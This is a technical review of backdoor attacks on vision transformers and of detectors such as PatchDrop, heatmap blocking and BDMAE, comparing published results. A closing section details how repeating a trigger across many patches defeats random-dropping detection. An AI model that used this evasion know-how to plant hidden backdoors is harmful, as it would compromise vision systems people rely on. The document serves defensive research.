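*You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced BadViT, an attack whose trigger fills exactly one 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner of the image. The attack optimizes the trigger's pixels to make the model attend as strongly as possible to that patch in every layer. After one epoch of fine-tuning with 10% poisoned images, the trigger made three sizes of DeiT classify every test image as the target class, bullfrog. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on two of the models and rose slightly on the smallest.

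The researchers then tested PatchDrop alone. They set the threshold using 1,000 clean ImageNet images and ran the detector on 500 clean and 500 triggered ones, varying the share of dropped patches and the number of trials T. Each entry below gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, in percent.

| Patches dropped | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.86 / 70.74 | 98.40 / 98.00 | 99.60 / 99.60 |
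| 2% | 49.10 / 47.90 | 85.23 / 86.17 | 89.62 / 88.58 |
| 5% | 22.95 / 25.85 | 37.52 / 40.28 | 35.93 / 38.08 |
| 10% | 12.78 / 15.03 | 12.38 / 17.23 | 14.97 / 17.43 |

The second number in each pair must be a false-alarm rate, although the paper labels it "TNR", which normally means the share of clean images that pass. With the usual meaning, the top right entry would describe an almost perfect detector, but Yuan and colleagues describe it as a failure because the detector wrongly flagged almost as many clean images as it caught triggered ones. Their description fits the rest of the table, where the two rates in each pair never differ by more than five points, although they range from 12% to 99.6% across pairs. This is expected if the trigger has no influence on which images the detector flags.

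The number of trials supports the same conclusion. If each trial drops 1% of the patches, a trigger that fills one patch survives all 100 trials in about 37% of images, so removing the trigger can't explain how PatchDrop caught 99.6% of triggered images. With ten trials, the trigger is dropped at least once in only about 10% of images, yet the detector flagged 71%. Something else caused the detector to flag images, and it affected clean images just as much.

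Under the percentile rule of Doan and colleagues, only about 10% of clean images should exceed the threshold, and dropping fewer patches should change fewer labels. But the table has false-alarm rates of up to 99.6%, and they rise as fewer patches are dropped. If the test also flagged images exactly at the threshold, it would flag nearly everything when hardly any labels change. But more trials would change more labels, so the rate should fall as trials are added, and in the table it rises. The implementation must therefore differ from the published rule in some way, though it is unclear how, and the rows for 1% and 2% are poor evidence about the method.

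The 10% row is more useful because it matches the recommended drop rate, and its false-alarm rates of 15% to 17% are not far above what the rule allows. In that row, PatchDrop flagged triggered images slightly less often than clean ones. With 500 images in each group, most of that difference could be sampling error, but the difference is in the same direction throughout the 5% row.

Shen and colleagues independently found that, at the recommended drop rate of 10%, PatchDrop also flagged ImageNet images with small triggers no more often than clean images. It flagged 6.15% of the images with two of their trigger squares, against 9.04% of clean images. It flagged none of the images with all three squares, where the backdoor still works if one square is lost.

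### Three familiar attacks on four data sets

*PASTA* (2026) covers more ground. The researchers ran both PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, with the 90th and 10th percentiles as thresholds, against six existing attacks and several versions of their own. They fine-tuned base-size vision transformers on full ImageNet, a ten-class subset of it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper reports an average detection rate of 10.34% at an average false-alarm rate of 9.79%, which it labels "FNR". (The 40 printed pairs average 9.65% and 9.87%, a small discrepancy that changes nothing.)

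The table gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate for three of the attacks. TrojViT uses an optimized trigger that covers several patches.

| Attack | ImageNet subset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.60 / 9.60 | 0.00 / 9.40 | 3.40 / 10.40 | 0.08 / 9.20 |
| BadViT | 35.40 / 11.00 | 0.00 / 9.80 | 0.54 / 8.80 | 0.00 / 10.00 |
| TrojViT | 0.20 / 11.20 | 3.80 / 9.80 | 0.00 / 8.00 | 49.41 / 16.20 |

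The detector's results were close to random guessing only on average. In 28 of the 40 combinations of attack and data set, it flagged fewer than 5% of triggered images, well below the rate for clean ones. The labels of these triggered images must have changed less often under PatchDrop than those of many clean images. PatchShuffle is meant to catch images with unusually stable labels, but it can't once its threshold falls to zero, which probably happened here.

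The result for the plain BadNets trigger is the most surprising, since Doan and colleagues used the same trigger. Their detection rates on the two transformers were between 90% and 96%, while the highest rate in *PASTA* is 3.40%. CIFAR-10 is the only data set that both papers used. On ViT, Doan and colleagues report 90.08% detection with 0.52% false alarms for that data set, and *PASTA* reports 3.40% detection with 10.40% false alarms.

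A few results do show real detection. The detector caught 35% of images with the BadViT trigger on the ImageNet subset and 49% of those with the TrojViT trigger on CIFAR-100, both about three times the false-alarm rate. It also caught up to 73% of images with the *PASTA* trigger when the trigger was in a single patch. The detection rate for an earlier attack by Subramanya and colleagues was 29.03% on the ImageNet subset, but this seems to be nine images out of 31, because the attack's success rates on that subset before and after dropping and shuffling are also all multiples of 1/31.

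### A test by defense researchers

Huang and colleagues used the detector as a baseline for their own, which looks for unusual patterns in the attention weights. They tested two of the same attacks and added BadCLIP, which uses an optimized local trigger to put a backdoor into CLIP.

| Attack | Model | Data set | Detection | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | Caltech-101 | 90.61% | 18.42% | 0.89 |
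| TrojViT | DeiT-S | TinyImageNet | 87.60% | 21.44% | 0.85 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 86.97% | 26.78% | 0.82 |

AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on the defender's threshold, so these values show that the counts themselves differ between clean and triggered images.

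These rates are the best independent support for the method, because people who propose a new detector have no reason to overstate an older one's performance. On BadViT and TrojViT, the method also had a higher AUC than TeCo, which degrades the image with blur and similar corruptions, and Scale-Up, which multiplies the pixel values. On BadCLIP, TeCo did better, with an AUC of 0.89.

The TrojViT attack shows an advantage of detectors that use only the model's labels. According to Huang and colleagues, it puts its backdoor in the final classification layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Two detectors that inspect the features before that layer caught only 50% and 5% of its triggered images.

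The false-alarm rates are a serious drawback, though, because a defender would have to inspect between a fifth and a quarter of all clean images. The new detector's false-alarm rates on the same three attacks were 1.58%, 5.94% and 0.17%, and it caught more triggered images for each attack.

### Why the results disagree

Even for the BadViT trigger alone, detection rates were near chance in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, between 0% and 35% in *PASTA*, and 91% in Huang and colleagues' test. The attack's design can't explain that spread. None of the papers isolates the cause, so the explanations here are inferences from their published results.

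The most obvious possible explanation is the data set. Doan and colleagues used data with 10, 43 and 200 classes, and their false-alarm rate on transformers had already reached 35% at 200 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so more clean images are close enough to a class boundary for a few missing patches to change their labels. A trigger in one patch disappears in only about a tenth of trials, too few to stand out from the label changes in clean images. This explanation fits the chance results on ImageNet, but not the 87% on BadCLIP, also measured on ImageNet, or the near-zero rates on CIFAR-10.

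The groups also differed in how much of the detector they ran. Yuan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used only PatchDrop. PatchShuffle may be the better test for BadViT, although the trigger is local. In *PASTA*, the BadViT trigger produced the target class in nearly 100% of images no matter which patch contained it. Moving whole patches around therefore shouldn't disable the trigger, and PatchShuffle flags images whose labels never change under shuffling. This may be how the detector reached 91% on Caltech-101, where shuffling probably changes the labels of most clean images.

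#### How much of the image went missing

The drop rate may explain a good part of the results in *PASTA*, but the paper does not state the rate. It says only that the researchers repeated each operation 100 times, each time on randomly selected patches or pairs of patches. That could mean 100 trials per image, or that they altered 100 of the 196 patches (51%) in every image.

The attack success rates on the ImageNet subset are more consistent with 100 patches than with 100 trials. Most are multiples of 0.2%, as expected from a single pass over the 500 validation images of ten classes. Averages over 100 trials would rarely be multiples of 0.2%.

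The size of the drop points in the same direction. The BadNets trigger there fills one patch, and its success rate fell from 99.80% to 58.20% after dropping. About 10% of the test images belong to the target class and would mostly keep that label without a trigger. If the backdoor fails only when its patch is gone, the share r of dropped patches should be about

r = (99.8 − 58.2) / (99.8 − 10) = 46%

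For the BadViT trigger, which fell from 100% to 54.20%, the same calculation gives 51%.

Shuffling also seems to have affected about half of the patches. The BadNets trigger succeeded on 55.80% of images after shuffling, but on an average of only 14.27% when the researchers placed it in each patch in turn. This implies that the trigger stayed in place in about half of the images. The BadViT trigger doesn't fit this explanation, because it works in any patch, yet its success rate fell to 66% under shuffling. Perhaps the shuffling cut through the trigger, or the scrambled surroundings weakened it.

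The loss of clean accuracy also suggests that many patches were dropped. The BadNets model's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 71.4%, whereas Shen and colleagues lost less than one point when they dropped 10% of patches, even though their task had 1,000 classes instead of ten.

If the detection test used the same settings, PatchDrop and PatchShuffle both ran far from the conditions that Doan and colleagues recommend. Dropping half of the image changes the labels of many clean images, which raises the PatchDrop threshold. A one-patch trigger then changes the label in about half of the trials, and PatchDrop misses it if more than a tenth of clean images change at least that often. Under PatchShuffle, moving only half of the patches lets too many clean images keep their labels, so that threshold falls toward zero. On the ImageNet subset, this could account for most of the failure on BadNets.

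Dropping 10% of patches would remove the trigger less often, but it would hardly ever change the predicted labels of clean images from ten quite different classes. The detector might well have worked at that rate.

#### Trigger size and fine-tuning

The size and position of the trigger matter too. *PASTA* uses a BadNets trigger of exactly one 16×16 patch. The square that Doan and colleagues used may have covered parts of several patches, in which case random dropping would disable it more often.

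Yuan and colleagues also found that a trigger misaligned with the model's patches makes a weaker backdoor. On DeiT-T, a white square that filled one patch succeeded on 96.3% of images, but a square of the same size spread over four patches succeeded on 91.1%. Two convolutional networks showed no such loss. Results for two plain-square "BadNets" triggers can therefore differ because the triggers are positioned differently relative to the patches.

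The backdoored models also differ in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets ViT of Doan and colleagues classified 98.93% of clean images correctly. The BadNets model in *PASTA* reached 94.84%, compared with 98.07% for a model without a backdoor, and on the ImageNet subset the same attack lowered clean accuracy from 96.8% to 89.0%. A model that fine-tuning has damaged this much probably changes its labels on clean images more easily, which raises the PatchDrop threshold and lets more triggered images through. The attack is also less realistic, because a drop of almost eight points might make a user suspicious before any detector runs.

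#### Who ran the tests

Researchers who present an attack want it to evade detection, so they have little reason to tune the defense. Yuan and colleagues did try 12 combinations of drop rate and number of trials, but their false-alarm rates suggest that something was wrong with the threshold. Researchers who propose a defense have the opposite incentive, and some false-alarm rates in the original study don't match its own rule either. Only Shen and colleagues describe the PatchDrop test in enough detail to check it by calculation, and their backdoor is unusual.

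The conflicting results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 remain the hardest to explain. Doan and colleagues found that their vision transformer lost little accuracy on this data set even with almost half of each image gone. A trigger that disappears in half of the trials should stand out clearly against such stable clean images, so even a very high drop rate would not explain a detection rate of 3.40%. The damaged model might explain it, as might a backdoor that responds to the blank squares, because the detector would then flag clean images more often than triggered ones, as it did. *PASTA* reports the effects of dropping only for the ImageNet subset, as accuracy and attack success, so its figures cannot show which explanation, if either, is right.

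## Masking the patches that drive the prediction

At its recommended setting, random dropping misses a one-patch trigger in about nine trials out of ten. A defender who can look inside the model can choose better which patches to remove, because a local trigger that controls the label should stand out in a map of the image regions the model relied on. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) find the region that contributed most to the prediction, cover it and classify the image again.

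### Covering the peak of a heatmap

The method has four steps:

1. The model classifies the image as usual.
2. The defender computes a heatmap for the resulting label, with one value per patch that estimates how much the patch contributed to it.
3. The defender adds up the heatmap values within a small sliding window, finds the window with the highest total and paints a black square there.
4. The model classifies the altered image, and the defender uses the new label.

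The heatmap comes from a method called GradRollout. In each layer ℓ, it multiplies every head's attention weights by the gradient of the label's score with respect to those weights, and averages over the heads. The resulting matrix Ā_ℓ has large entries only where attention is strong and also matters for this label. Leaving out normalization, the method then combines the layers as

R = (I + Ā_L) ⋯ (I + Ā_2)(I + Ā_1)

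where L is the number of layers and the identity matrix I stands for the part of each token that a layer passes on unchanged. The class token's row of R gives the heatmap.

Subramanya and colleagues say their defense needs two forward passes per image, or twice the usual time. The gradients also need a backward pass, so it actually takes somewhat longer, but still far less time than the 41 classifications that PatchDrop and PatchShuffle need with 20 trials each.

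The black square was 30×30 pixels, the same size as the trigger, which assumes that the defender roughly knows that size. Subramanya and colleagues consider this reasonable because triggers are usually small. To test how much a wrong guess matters, they varied the square from 10×10 to 70×70 pixels. The attack success rate was lowest at 30×30 but stayed below the undefended rate at every size, and accuracy on clean images changed little.

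### Results on a hidden trigger

The test attack, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, was harder to trace than BadNets. Its poisoned images look like ordinary pictures of the target class and carry the correct label. The attacker adjusts their pixels slightly so that the model's internal features for them resemble those of a picture from another class, the source class, with the trigger on it. The trigger therefore never appears in the training images.

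As in their BadNets test, Subramanya and colleagues poisoned 600 ImageNet images and trained only the final layer. They averaged the results over ten pairs of source and target class. The last column shows how closely the black square matched the trigger, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy, before → after blocking | Attack success, before → after | Overlap with trigger |
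|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | transformer | 79.0% → 76.9% | 61.4% → 16.4% | 0.47 |
| CaiT | transformer | 81.7% → 74.2% | 81.6% → 31.0% | 0.66 |
| PatchConv | convolutional, with attention at the end | 80.3% → 76.0% | 38.4% → 14.4% | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 71.6% → 59.0% | 55.0% → 49.0% | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | convolutional | 66.7% → 55.4% | 41.8% → 42.6% | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 73.9% → 63.5% | 34.8% → 37.2% | 0.04 |

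For two squares of equal size, an overlap of 0.47 means that one hides 64% of the other. Hiding part of the trigger often seems to be enough, since attack success fell by about the same share on PatchConv as on CaiT, even though PatchConv had less than half the overlap.

Blocking lowers CaiT's accuracy by an uncertain amount. The 2022 version of the study lists accuracy before blocking as 85.3% and the version published in 2024 lists it as 81.7%, but both list 74.2% afterward, so the loss is either 11.1 or 7.5 percentage points.

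Blocking also often restores the right label. ViT-Base assigned 21.4% of the triggered images to their true class before blocking and 66.0% after it, compared with 77.4% for the same images without a trigger. Results varied widely between class pairs. Attack success fell from 84% to 6% for a trigger that made the model label electric locomotives as tiger beetles, but only from 68% to 30% for one that made it label mountain bikes as iPods.

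On ResNet50, blocking raised the mountain bike attack's success rate from 42% to 62% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures of mountain bikes from 74% to 38%. The heatmap evidently peaked on the bicycle, so the square hid the real object and left the trigger visible.

Subramanya and colleagues tried three heatmap methods on ResNet18, and none lowered attack success. They blame the architecture rather than the heatmaps, but that goes too far, because heatmaps do find triggers in convolutional networks trained on visible ones. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested Februus, an older defense that removes the region a heatmap highlights and fills the gap with a generative model. On a ResNet18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with visible triggers, it cut attack success from 99.9% to 6.1%, although they chose its settings knowing the results. The failure Subramanya and colleagues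 saw may therefore be specific to hidden triggers, or to models in which only the final layer learned the backdoor.

Blocking did little against WaNet's warp. On ViT-Base, attack success fell from 41.8% to 36.0% with heatmap-guided blocking and to 39.6% with a randomly placed square. The difference between the two methods is only about 18 of the 500 test images (50 for each of ten class pairs). Huang and colleagues suggest that image-wide triggers are hard to locate because they affect attention heads unevenly. A conspicuous local trigger draws nearly all heads to the same spot, but with a faint image-wide trigger, some heads attend to almost the whole image and others to a few patches, so a single square cannot cover all the affected areas.

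A defender who controls training can prepare the model for blocking. When Subramanya and colleagues blacked out the most important region of each training image, accuracy on clean source-class images after blocking rose from 73.2% to 76.4%, and attack success fell from 16.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the tokens instead gave 82.7% and 8.0%, but this comparison is doubtful. The token-deleting model's reported accuracy before blocking, 88.33%, is impossible with 500 images but matches 265 correct out of 300, so the average probably covers only six class pairs. The choice of pairs could affect the average, since accuracy on the ten source classes ranged from 42% to 92%.

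### The 2026 re-test

*PASTA* tested blocking on the same backdoored models on which PatchDrop and PatchShuffle had mostly failed. The table shows the results, in percent, before and after blocking for the ten-class ImageNet subset and for all of ImageNet.

| Attack | Subset, clean accuracy | Subset, attack success | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.00 → 88.00 | 99.80 → 11.80 | 70.23 → 66.62 | 99.93 → 3.01 |
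| BadViT | 96.00 → 87.00 | 100.00 → 52.00 | 77.99 → 67.01 | 99.85 → 98.42 |
| TrojViT | 96.40 → 92.00 | 99.60 → 94.80 | 79.01 → 74.81 | 99.68 → 99.41 |
| DBIA | 95.40 → 91.60 | 100.00 → 100.00 | 74.33 → 72.34 | 100.00 → 100.00 |
| Hidden trigger | 86.00 → 79.00 | 77.42 → 50.00 | 68.85 → 57.80 | 81.33 → 72.16 |
| WaNet | 92.80 → 87.20 | 92.40 → 78.40 | 78.04 → 68.49 | 96.65 → 88.75 |

Blocking almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor. About a tenth of the subset's images belong to the target class, so 11.80% is close to the lowest possible value. Blocking also did far better than the random tests here, which caught almost none of these triggered images.

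Trigger size explains the failures against TrojViT and DBIA. TrojViT's trigger covers several patches, and DBIA's measures 48×48 pixels, so a 30×30 square would hide at most 39% of it.

BadViT is more puzzling, because its trigger fills a single patch and is designed to attract attention, which should make it the easiest to find. One possible explanation is that the square misses part of the trigger and the rest is strong enough to work. *PASTA* measured how much each trigger changes the pixels. The BadViT trigger changed them about five times as much on ImageNet, where blocking failed completely, as on the subset, where blocking worked half the time. On CIFAR-10 the change was in between, and blocking still failed, with 99.31% attack success. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it.

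The re-test did not reproduce the original success against the hidden trigger either. Attack success on ImageNet fell by only nine points, compared with 45 for ViT-Base in the original study, and clean accuracy fell by eleven. Both studies used a base-size vision transformer, but the re-test's backdoored model classified only 68.85% of clean images correctly, ten points less than the original one, so the two models must differ considerably.

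Blocking reduced clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100, by 9 to 19 points depending on the attack. It also cut WaNet's success rate there from 99.33% to 1.56%, but the model lost 17 points of clean accuracy. One square cannot remove a warp that covers the whole image, so blocking more likely disrupted the model's predictions in general, including the backdoored ones.

### Targeted and random masking

Blocking needs no clean images or threshold, and it returns a label for every image. PatchDrop only flags suspicious images, and someone then has to decide what to do with them. But blocking needs access to the model's attention weights and gradients, while PatchDrop needs only its predicted labels. Blocking also alters every clean image, so it lowers accuracy even when there is no attack.

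A defender could avoid this loss in accuracy by using blocking to detect attacks, flagging an image if its label changes and otherwise keeping the original label. For ViT-Base and the hidden trigger, the published figures imply that the label would change for at least 73% of the images on which the attack had succeeded. The figures don't determine the false-alarm rate. It must be at least 2.1%, the loss in clean accuracy, but could be much higher if blocking also changes the labels of many images that the model misclassifies.

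Shen and colleagues tested both approaches against their backdoor that needs two of three small squares. PatchDrop hardly helped, but BDVT, a defense that masks one selected window of the image, cut attack success from 98.3% to 14.38% when an image carried two squares, because the window often covered one of them and the backdoor then had too few left. (If the image carries a spare square, a single window is no longer enough.)

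Still, blocking the patches that a heatmap highlights is not always better than dropping or shuffling patches at random. On CIFAR-100, PatchDrop and PatchShuffle together caught 49% of the images with the TrojViT trigger, whereas blocking lowered that attack's success by less than two percentage points. If the heatmap highlights the wrong patches, blocking fails on every attempt, while random trials sometimes hit the trigger.

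### Filling in the hidden patches

Random masking can cover the trigger much more often if a model restores the rest of the picture. BDMAE, a method by Sun and colleagues, does this with a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct whole pictures from a quarter of their patches. It needs only the classifier's labels and no clean images from the task. It finds the trigger in two ways, both starting from 25 copies of the image in which the autoencoder has filled in a random 75% of the 196 patches.

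The first way compares pictures. An autoencoder that has not seen the trigger will not draw it, so the reconstruction should differ from the original most where the trigger is. BDMAE measures this with a standard index of structural similarity between images. The second way uses the labels. With m_t(j) = 1 if trial t hid patch j and 0 otherwise, the score of patch j is

S(j) = (1/25) Σₜ m_t(j) · 1[label changed in trial t]

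Suppose the trigger fills one patch and the label changes exactly when that patch is hidden. The trigger patch then scores about 0.75. Any other patch gains score only in trials that hide both, so it averages about 0.56. No patch can score higher than the trigger, and only about one other ties with it by chance. In practice, reconstruction sometimes changes the label by itself, so the scores are noisier.

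The label score is less reliable at detecting large triggers. If any visible part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, a random mask disables a four-patch trigger in 32% of trials and a nine-patch trigger in 8%. Sun and colleagues found that the label score did get worse as triggers grew, while the picture comparison missed single-pixel triggers, so they average the two scores.

Before averaging, BDMAE refines each score in ten more trials. In each trial, it hides half of the most suspicious patches, favoring adjacent ones because most triggers are connected. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the hidden patches and lowers those of the suspicious patches it left visible. Otherwise, it does the opposite. Finally, the autoencoder replaces the high-scoring patches, at most about a quarter of the image, and the classifier labels the result. With these settings, I count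 47 classifications and 50 runs of the autoencoder per image.

The table gives percentages for the larger of two autoencoders, averaged over several visible triggers. The classifiers were all convolutional networks, which handle black squares badly and so gain the most from having the gaps filled.

| Data set | Clean images classified correctly, before → after | Triggered images classified correctly, before → after |
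|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 → 92.7 | 0.9 → 91.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.5 → 98.4 | 1.4 → 96.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 → 83.9 | 9.7 → 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 → 72.6 | 0.5 → 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 → 69.5 | 0.2 → 73.9 |

On small images, BDMAE restores nearly all labels with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss grows with the number of classes, and it also affects a model without a backdoor, whose accuracy falls from 82.7% to 69.8% with 100 classes. With 50 and 100 classes, BDMAE classified triggered images more accurately than clean ones. A clean image has no trigger to find, so the highest scores probably fall on patches the label depends on. The picture comparison seems to cause part of the loss, since large photographs contain detail the autoencoder cannot reproduce. With the label score alone, clean accuracy on 100 classes was about 73%.

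Sun and colleagues also adapted PatchCleanser, which moves rectangular masks across the image in two rounds and compares the predicted labels. In a test with 100 classes, their variant classified 78.0% of triggered images correctly, more than BDMAE did, but only 52.1% of clean images.

BDMAE is limited to local triggers, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Even the "Blended" attack in their tests is local, since it uses a faint square of noise in one corner. A reflection or warp trigger remains in every visible patch, and the autoencoder may reproduce it in the patches it fills in. The final step then leaves about three quarters of the image untouched. Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the whole image first, for example by blurring it, but did not test this combination.

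### Masking when there is no label to compare

Models that write captions or control robots do not choose from a fixed list of labels, so newer defenses look for the trigger's effect inside the model. According to Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS hides more and more of the image and groups the resulting features to spot abnormal changes, and DeDe trains a decoder to detect abnormal features.

*When Attention Betrays* (2026) criticizes DeDe for masking at random, which often damages the image content. Its defense, designed for robots that act on camera images, locates tokens with abnormal attention, then uses a small decoder to reconstruct the image without the trigger. It thus combines the targeting of heatmap blocking with the repair step of BDMAE.

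*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that image tokens at the trigger's location draw attention away from the user's text prompt in these models. A common way to speed up such models is to delete image tokens that receive little attention, which would tend to keep such a trigger and remove the harmless background around it. A defense has to remove the tokens that receive too much attention instead, which works only as long as the trigger attracts more attention than the objects in the picture.

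## Evasion by repeating the trigger in many patches

PatchDrop depends on removing the trigger in some of its random trials. If it drops six of 64 patches, it hits a trigger confined to one patch about once in eleven trials. An attacker can make those hits useless by putting the same trigger in several patches, if any one copy is enough to activate the backdoor. The model must therefore react to the trigger wherever it appears. In the experiments in *PASTA*, vision transformers often did so even when every trigger in the training images was in the same place.

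### Moving a trigger after training

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet with a trigger of random pixel values that filled exactly one patch at the center of the image. They then placed the trigger in each of the 196 patches in turn. The attack success rate across these positions averaged 99.30% when the trigger replaced the patch's pixels, and 79.76% when they added it faintly to the existing pixels.

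The same test on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave about 10%, roughly the share of CIFAR-10 images that already belong to the target class. The trigger therefore had almost no effect outside its original position. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet averaged 5.04% with a 3×3-pixel trigger and 7.52% with a 9×9-pixel one.

This comparison favors the transformer, because the researchers moved its trigger by whole patches but moved the trigger in the convolutional networks by single pixels. Gu, Tresp and Qin had tested both kinds of shift with adversarial patches, which an attacker optimizes to cause an error on one particular image. After a shift of one whole patch, an adversarial patch still fooled DeiT-tiny on about 29% of images, but after a shift of one pixel it fooled the model on only about 2.5%. On two ResNets, the rate stayed below 0.7% for every shift, including shifts of 16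 and 32 pixels. The transformer therefore has an advantage only when the pattern lands exactly on another patch, and that advantage can be modest. On the larger DeiT-small, a shift of one patch reduced the rate from 61.5% to 8.4%.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar sensitivity in backdoored convolutional networks in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. Moving a small square trigger by two or three pixels on CIFAR-10 cut attack success from 100% to below 50%, and flipping the whole image before classification cut it to about 1%. But when they randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the backdoor tolerated these changes. A convolutional network can therefore learn to react to a trigger in many places, though it seems to need varied training examples.

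*TrojViT* (2022) describes backdoors in convolutional networks as insensitive to the trigger's position but reports a huge difference between two positions on a vision transformer. This is compatible with a patch-filling trigger that works after it is moved, because the paper probably compares attacks that use the same position in training and at test time. In such attacks on a vision transformer, a square that cuts across several patches makes a weaker trigger than one that fills a patch.

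### Why attention allows the move

A vision transformer turns a patch with pixel content t at position p into the token Wt + e_p, where e_p is the position embedding. Leaving out normalization, the token's key in the first attention layer is

k_p = W_K(Wt + e_p) = W_K W t + W_K e_p

The embedding of a trigger patch is the sum of a content term, which is the same wherever the trigger appears, and a position term. The class token's attention score for the patch and the value vector it reads from the patch split in the same way. If the content term is large, the class token attends strongly to the trigger in any patch and receives nearly the same information from it.

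As expected, the trigger's position mattered less when the trigger was stronger. Raising the strength of the faint trigger eightfold increased its average success over all positions from 67.01% to 98.89%.

The small convolutional network connects its last feature maps to the output through layers with separate weights for each position. During training, a trigger that always appears in one corner affects only the weights for that corner.

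The explanation also fits the places where the trigger failed. A trigger from the center of the image worked much less well in the four corner patches, and a faint trigger from the top left corner worked well only in its own row and column. Learned position embeddings tend to be similar for patches that are close together or share a row or column. The corner patches are farthest from the center in both row and column, so their position embeddings probably differ most from the center's. Similarly, *Patch-Fool* (2022) reports that adversarial patches optimized for the center of an image transferred to neighboring patches but poorly to distant ones.

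Transformers are less likely to be simply ignoring corners, because Gu, Tresp and Qin found DeiT about equally easy to fool at every position when they optimized the adversarial patch for that position. An attacker can therefore probably fix the weakness by also training with triggers in the corners. Training with triggers in two patches nearer the center raised the faint trigger's average success by about ten points, while training with triggers only in two opposite corners lowered it to 68.82%.

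### Triggers that stay tied to one place

Not every trigger that fills a patch works at every position. In the same study, the plain BadNets square averaged 1.17% over all positions on ImageNet, while BadViT's optimized trigger averaged 99.83%. Trigger strength does not explain the difference, because on the ten-class ImageNet subset both triggers changed the pixels by almost exactly the same total amount, yet BadNets averaged 14.27% and BadViT 100%.

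This may be because a plain square looks like parts of ordinary photographs, such as a piece of wall or sky. A model that reacted to such squares anywhere in an image would mislabel clean training images, so training pushes it to use position as well. Random or optimized pixels don't resemble anything in the clean images, so the model can identify them by content alone.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, offer some indirect support. They used known triggers to find a backdoor's internal signal, then added that signal to clean images at different layers. For fixed triggers such as BadNets, they had to add the signal to all tokens in early layers, while adding it to the class token alone worked only in later layers. They conclude that detecting such triggers depends more on position than detecting a warp, whose traces the model can detect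 in each token separately.

Attention alone does not make a trigger work wherever it is placed. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested an object detector that passes images through a ResNet-18 and then a transformer. A trigger trained in the top left corner had an average attack success rate of only 3.6% to 4.4% over 144 positions. The tokens in this model come from convolutional features, so moving a trigger can change them before attention begins. Training in the corner may also have contributed, since triggers trained there work poorly at other positions in the plain vision transformer too.

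### How copies defeat random dropping

Suppose the attacker puts c copies of a trigger into c different squares of the defender's grid, and any one copy activates the backdoor. PatchDrop changes the label only if it removes all of them in the same trial. When it drops M of L squares, the chance of that is

[M(M − 1)…(M − c + 1)] / [L(L − 1)…(L − c + 1)]

With four copies on the recommended 8×8 grid and six squares dropped, the chance of dropping every copy is (6 · 5 · 4 · 3) / (64 · 63 · 62 · 61), or about 0.002%. The table compares this case with a trigger that needs all of its squares, calculated in the earlier section on PatchDrop.

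| Squares with trigger content | Chance per trial if all are needed | Chance per trial if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 0.002% |

Running more trials hardly helps. With four copies of the trigger, the chance that at least one of 100 trials removes them all is about 0.24%. With seven copies, no trial can remove them all, because PatchDrop removes only six squares per trial.

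Dropping more of the image does not solve the problem either. Dropping half of the grid removes every copy of the trigger in 5.7% of trials when there are four copies, but in only 0.04% when there are ten. At that drop rate, the model's predictions also change for many clean images from harder data sets, so the threshold for F_d rises.

### Measured success after dropping and shuffling

The attack in *PASTA* uses a faint trigger that fills one patch, and trains the model with triggers at several positions, including the corners. Its average success rate over all positions was 97.70% to 99.99%, depending on the data set. The average was also above 99% on four other transformers, including a large ViT and a small DeiT. Clean accuracy fell by about four points on ImageNet and by less than one point on the ten-class subset and CIFAR-10.

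The researchers then disturbed the patches of triggered images from the ten-class ImageNet subset. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Copies of the trigger | After dropping | After shuffling | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, same patch in every image | 38.20 | 43.00 | 34.00 |
| One, random patch | 37.40 | 43.00 | 33.60 |
| Ten, same patches in every image | 92.60 | 92.20 | 88.20 |
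| Twenty, random patches | 96.00 | 96.60 | 93.00 |

Choosing a new random position for each image made no difference when the trigger appeared only once, as expected, because the dropped patches are also random. Nearly all of the attack's gain came from the number of copies.

The attack still succeeds slightly less often than the patch counts predict. If the researchers dropped about 100 of the 196 patches, as their success rates suggest, at least one of ten copies remains in 99.9% of images, yet the attack failed on 7.4%. A single copy remains in 49% of images, but the attack succeeded on 38.20%, so an intact copy worked at most 78% of the time. The blank patches apparently weaken the faint trigger even when they don't cover it, which did not happen with the backdoor of Shen and colleagues.

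One copy of the trigger succeeded on only 43.00% of shuffled images, a drop similar to that of BadViT's trigger. This effect of shuffling is harder to explain, because a trigger that works in any patch should still work after being moved. Ten copies restored most of the lost success, presumably because several remained usable in each image.

### The full detector

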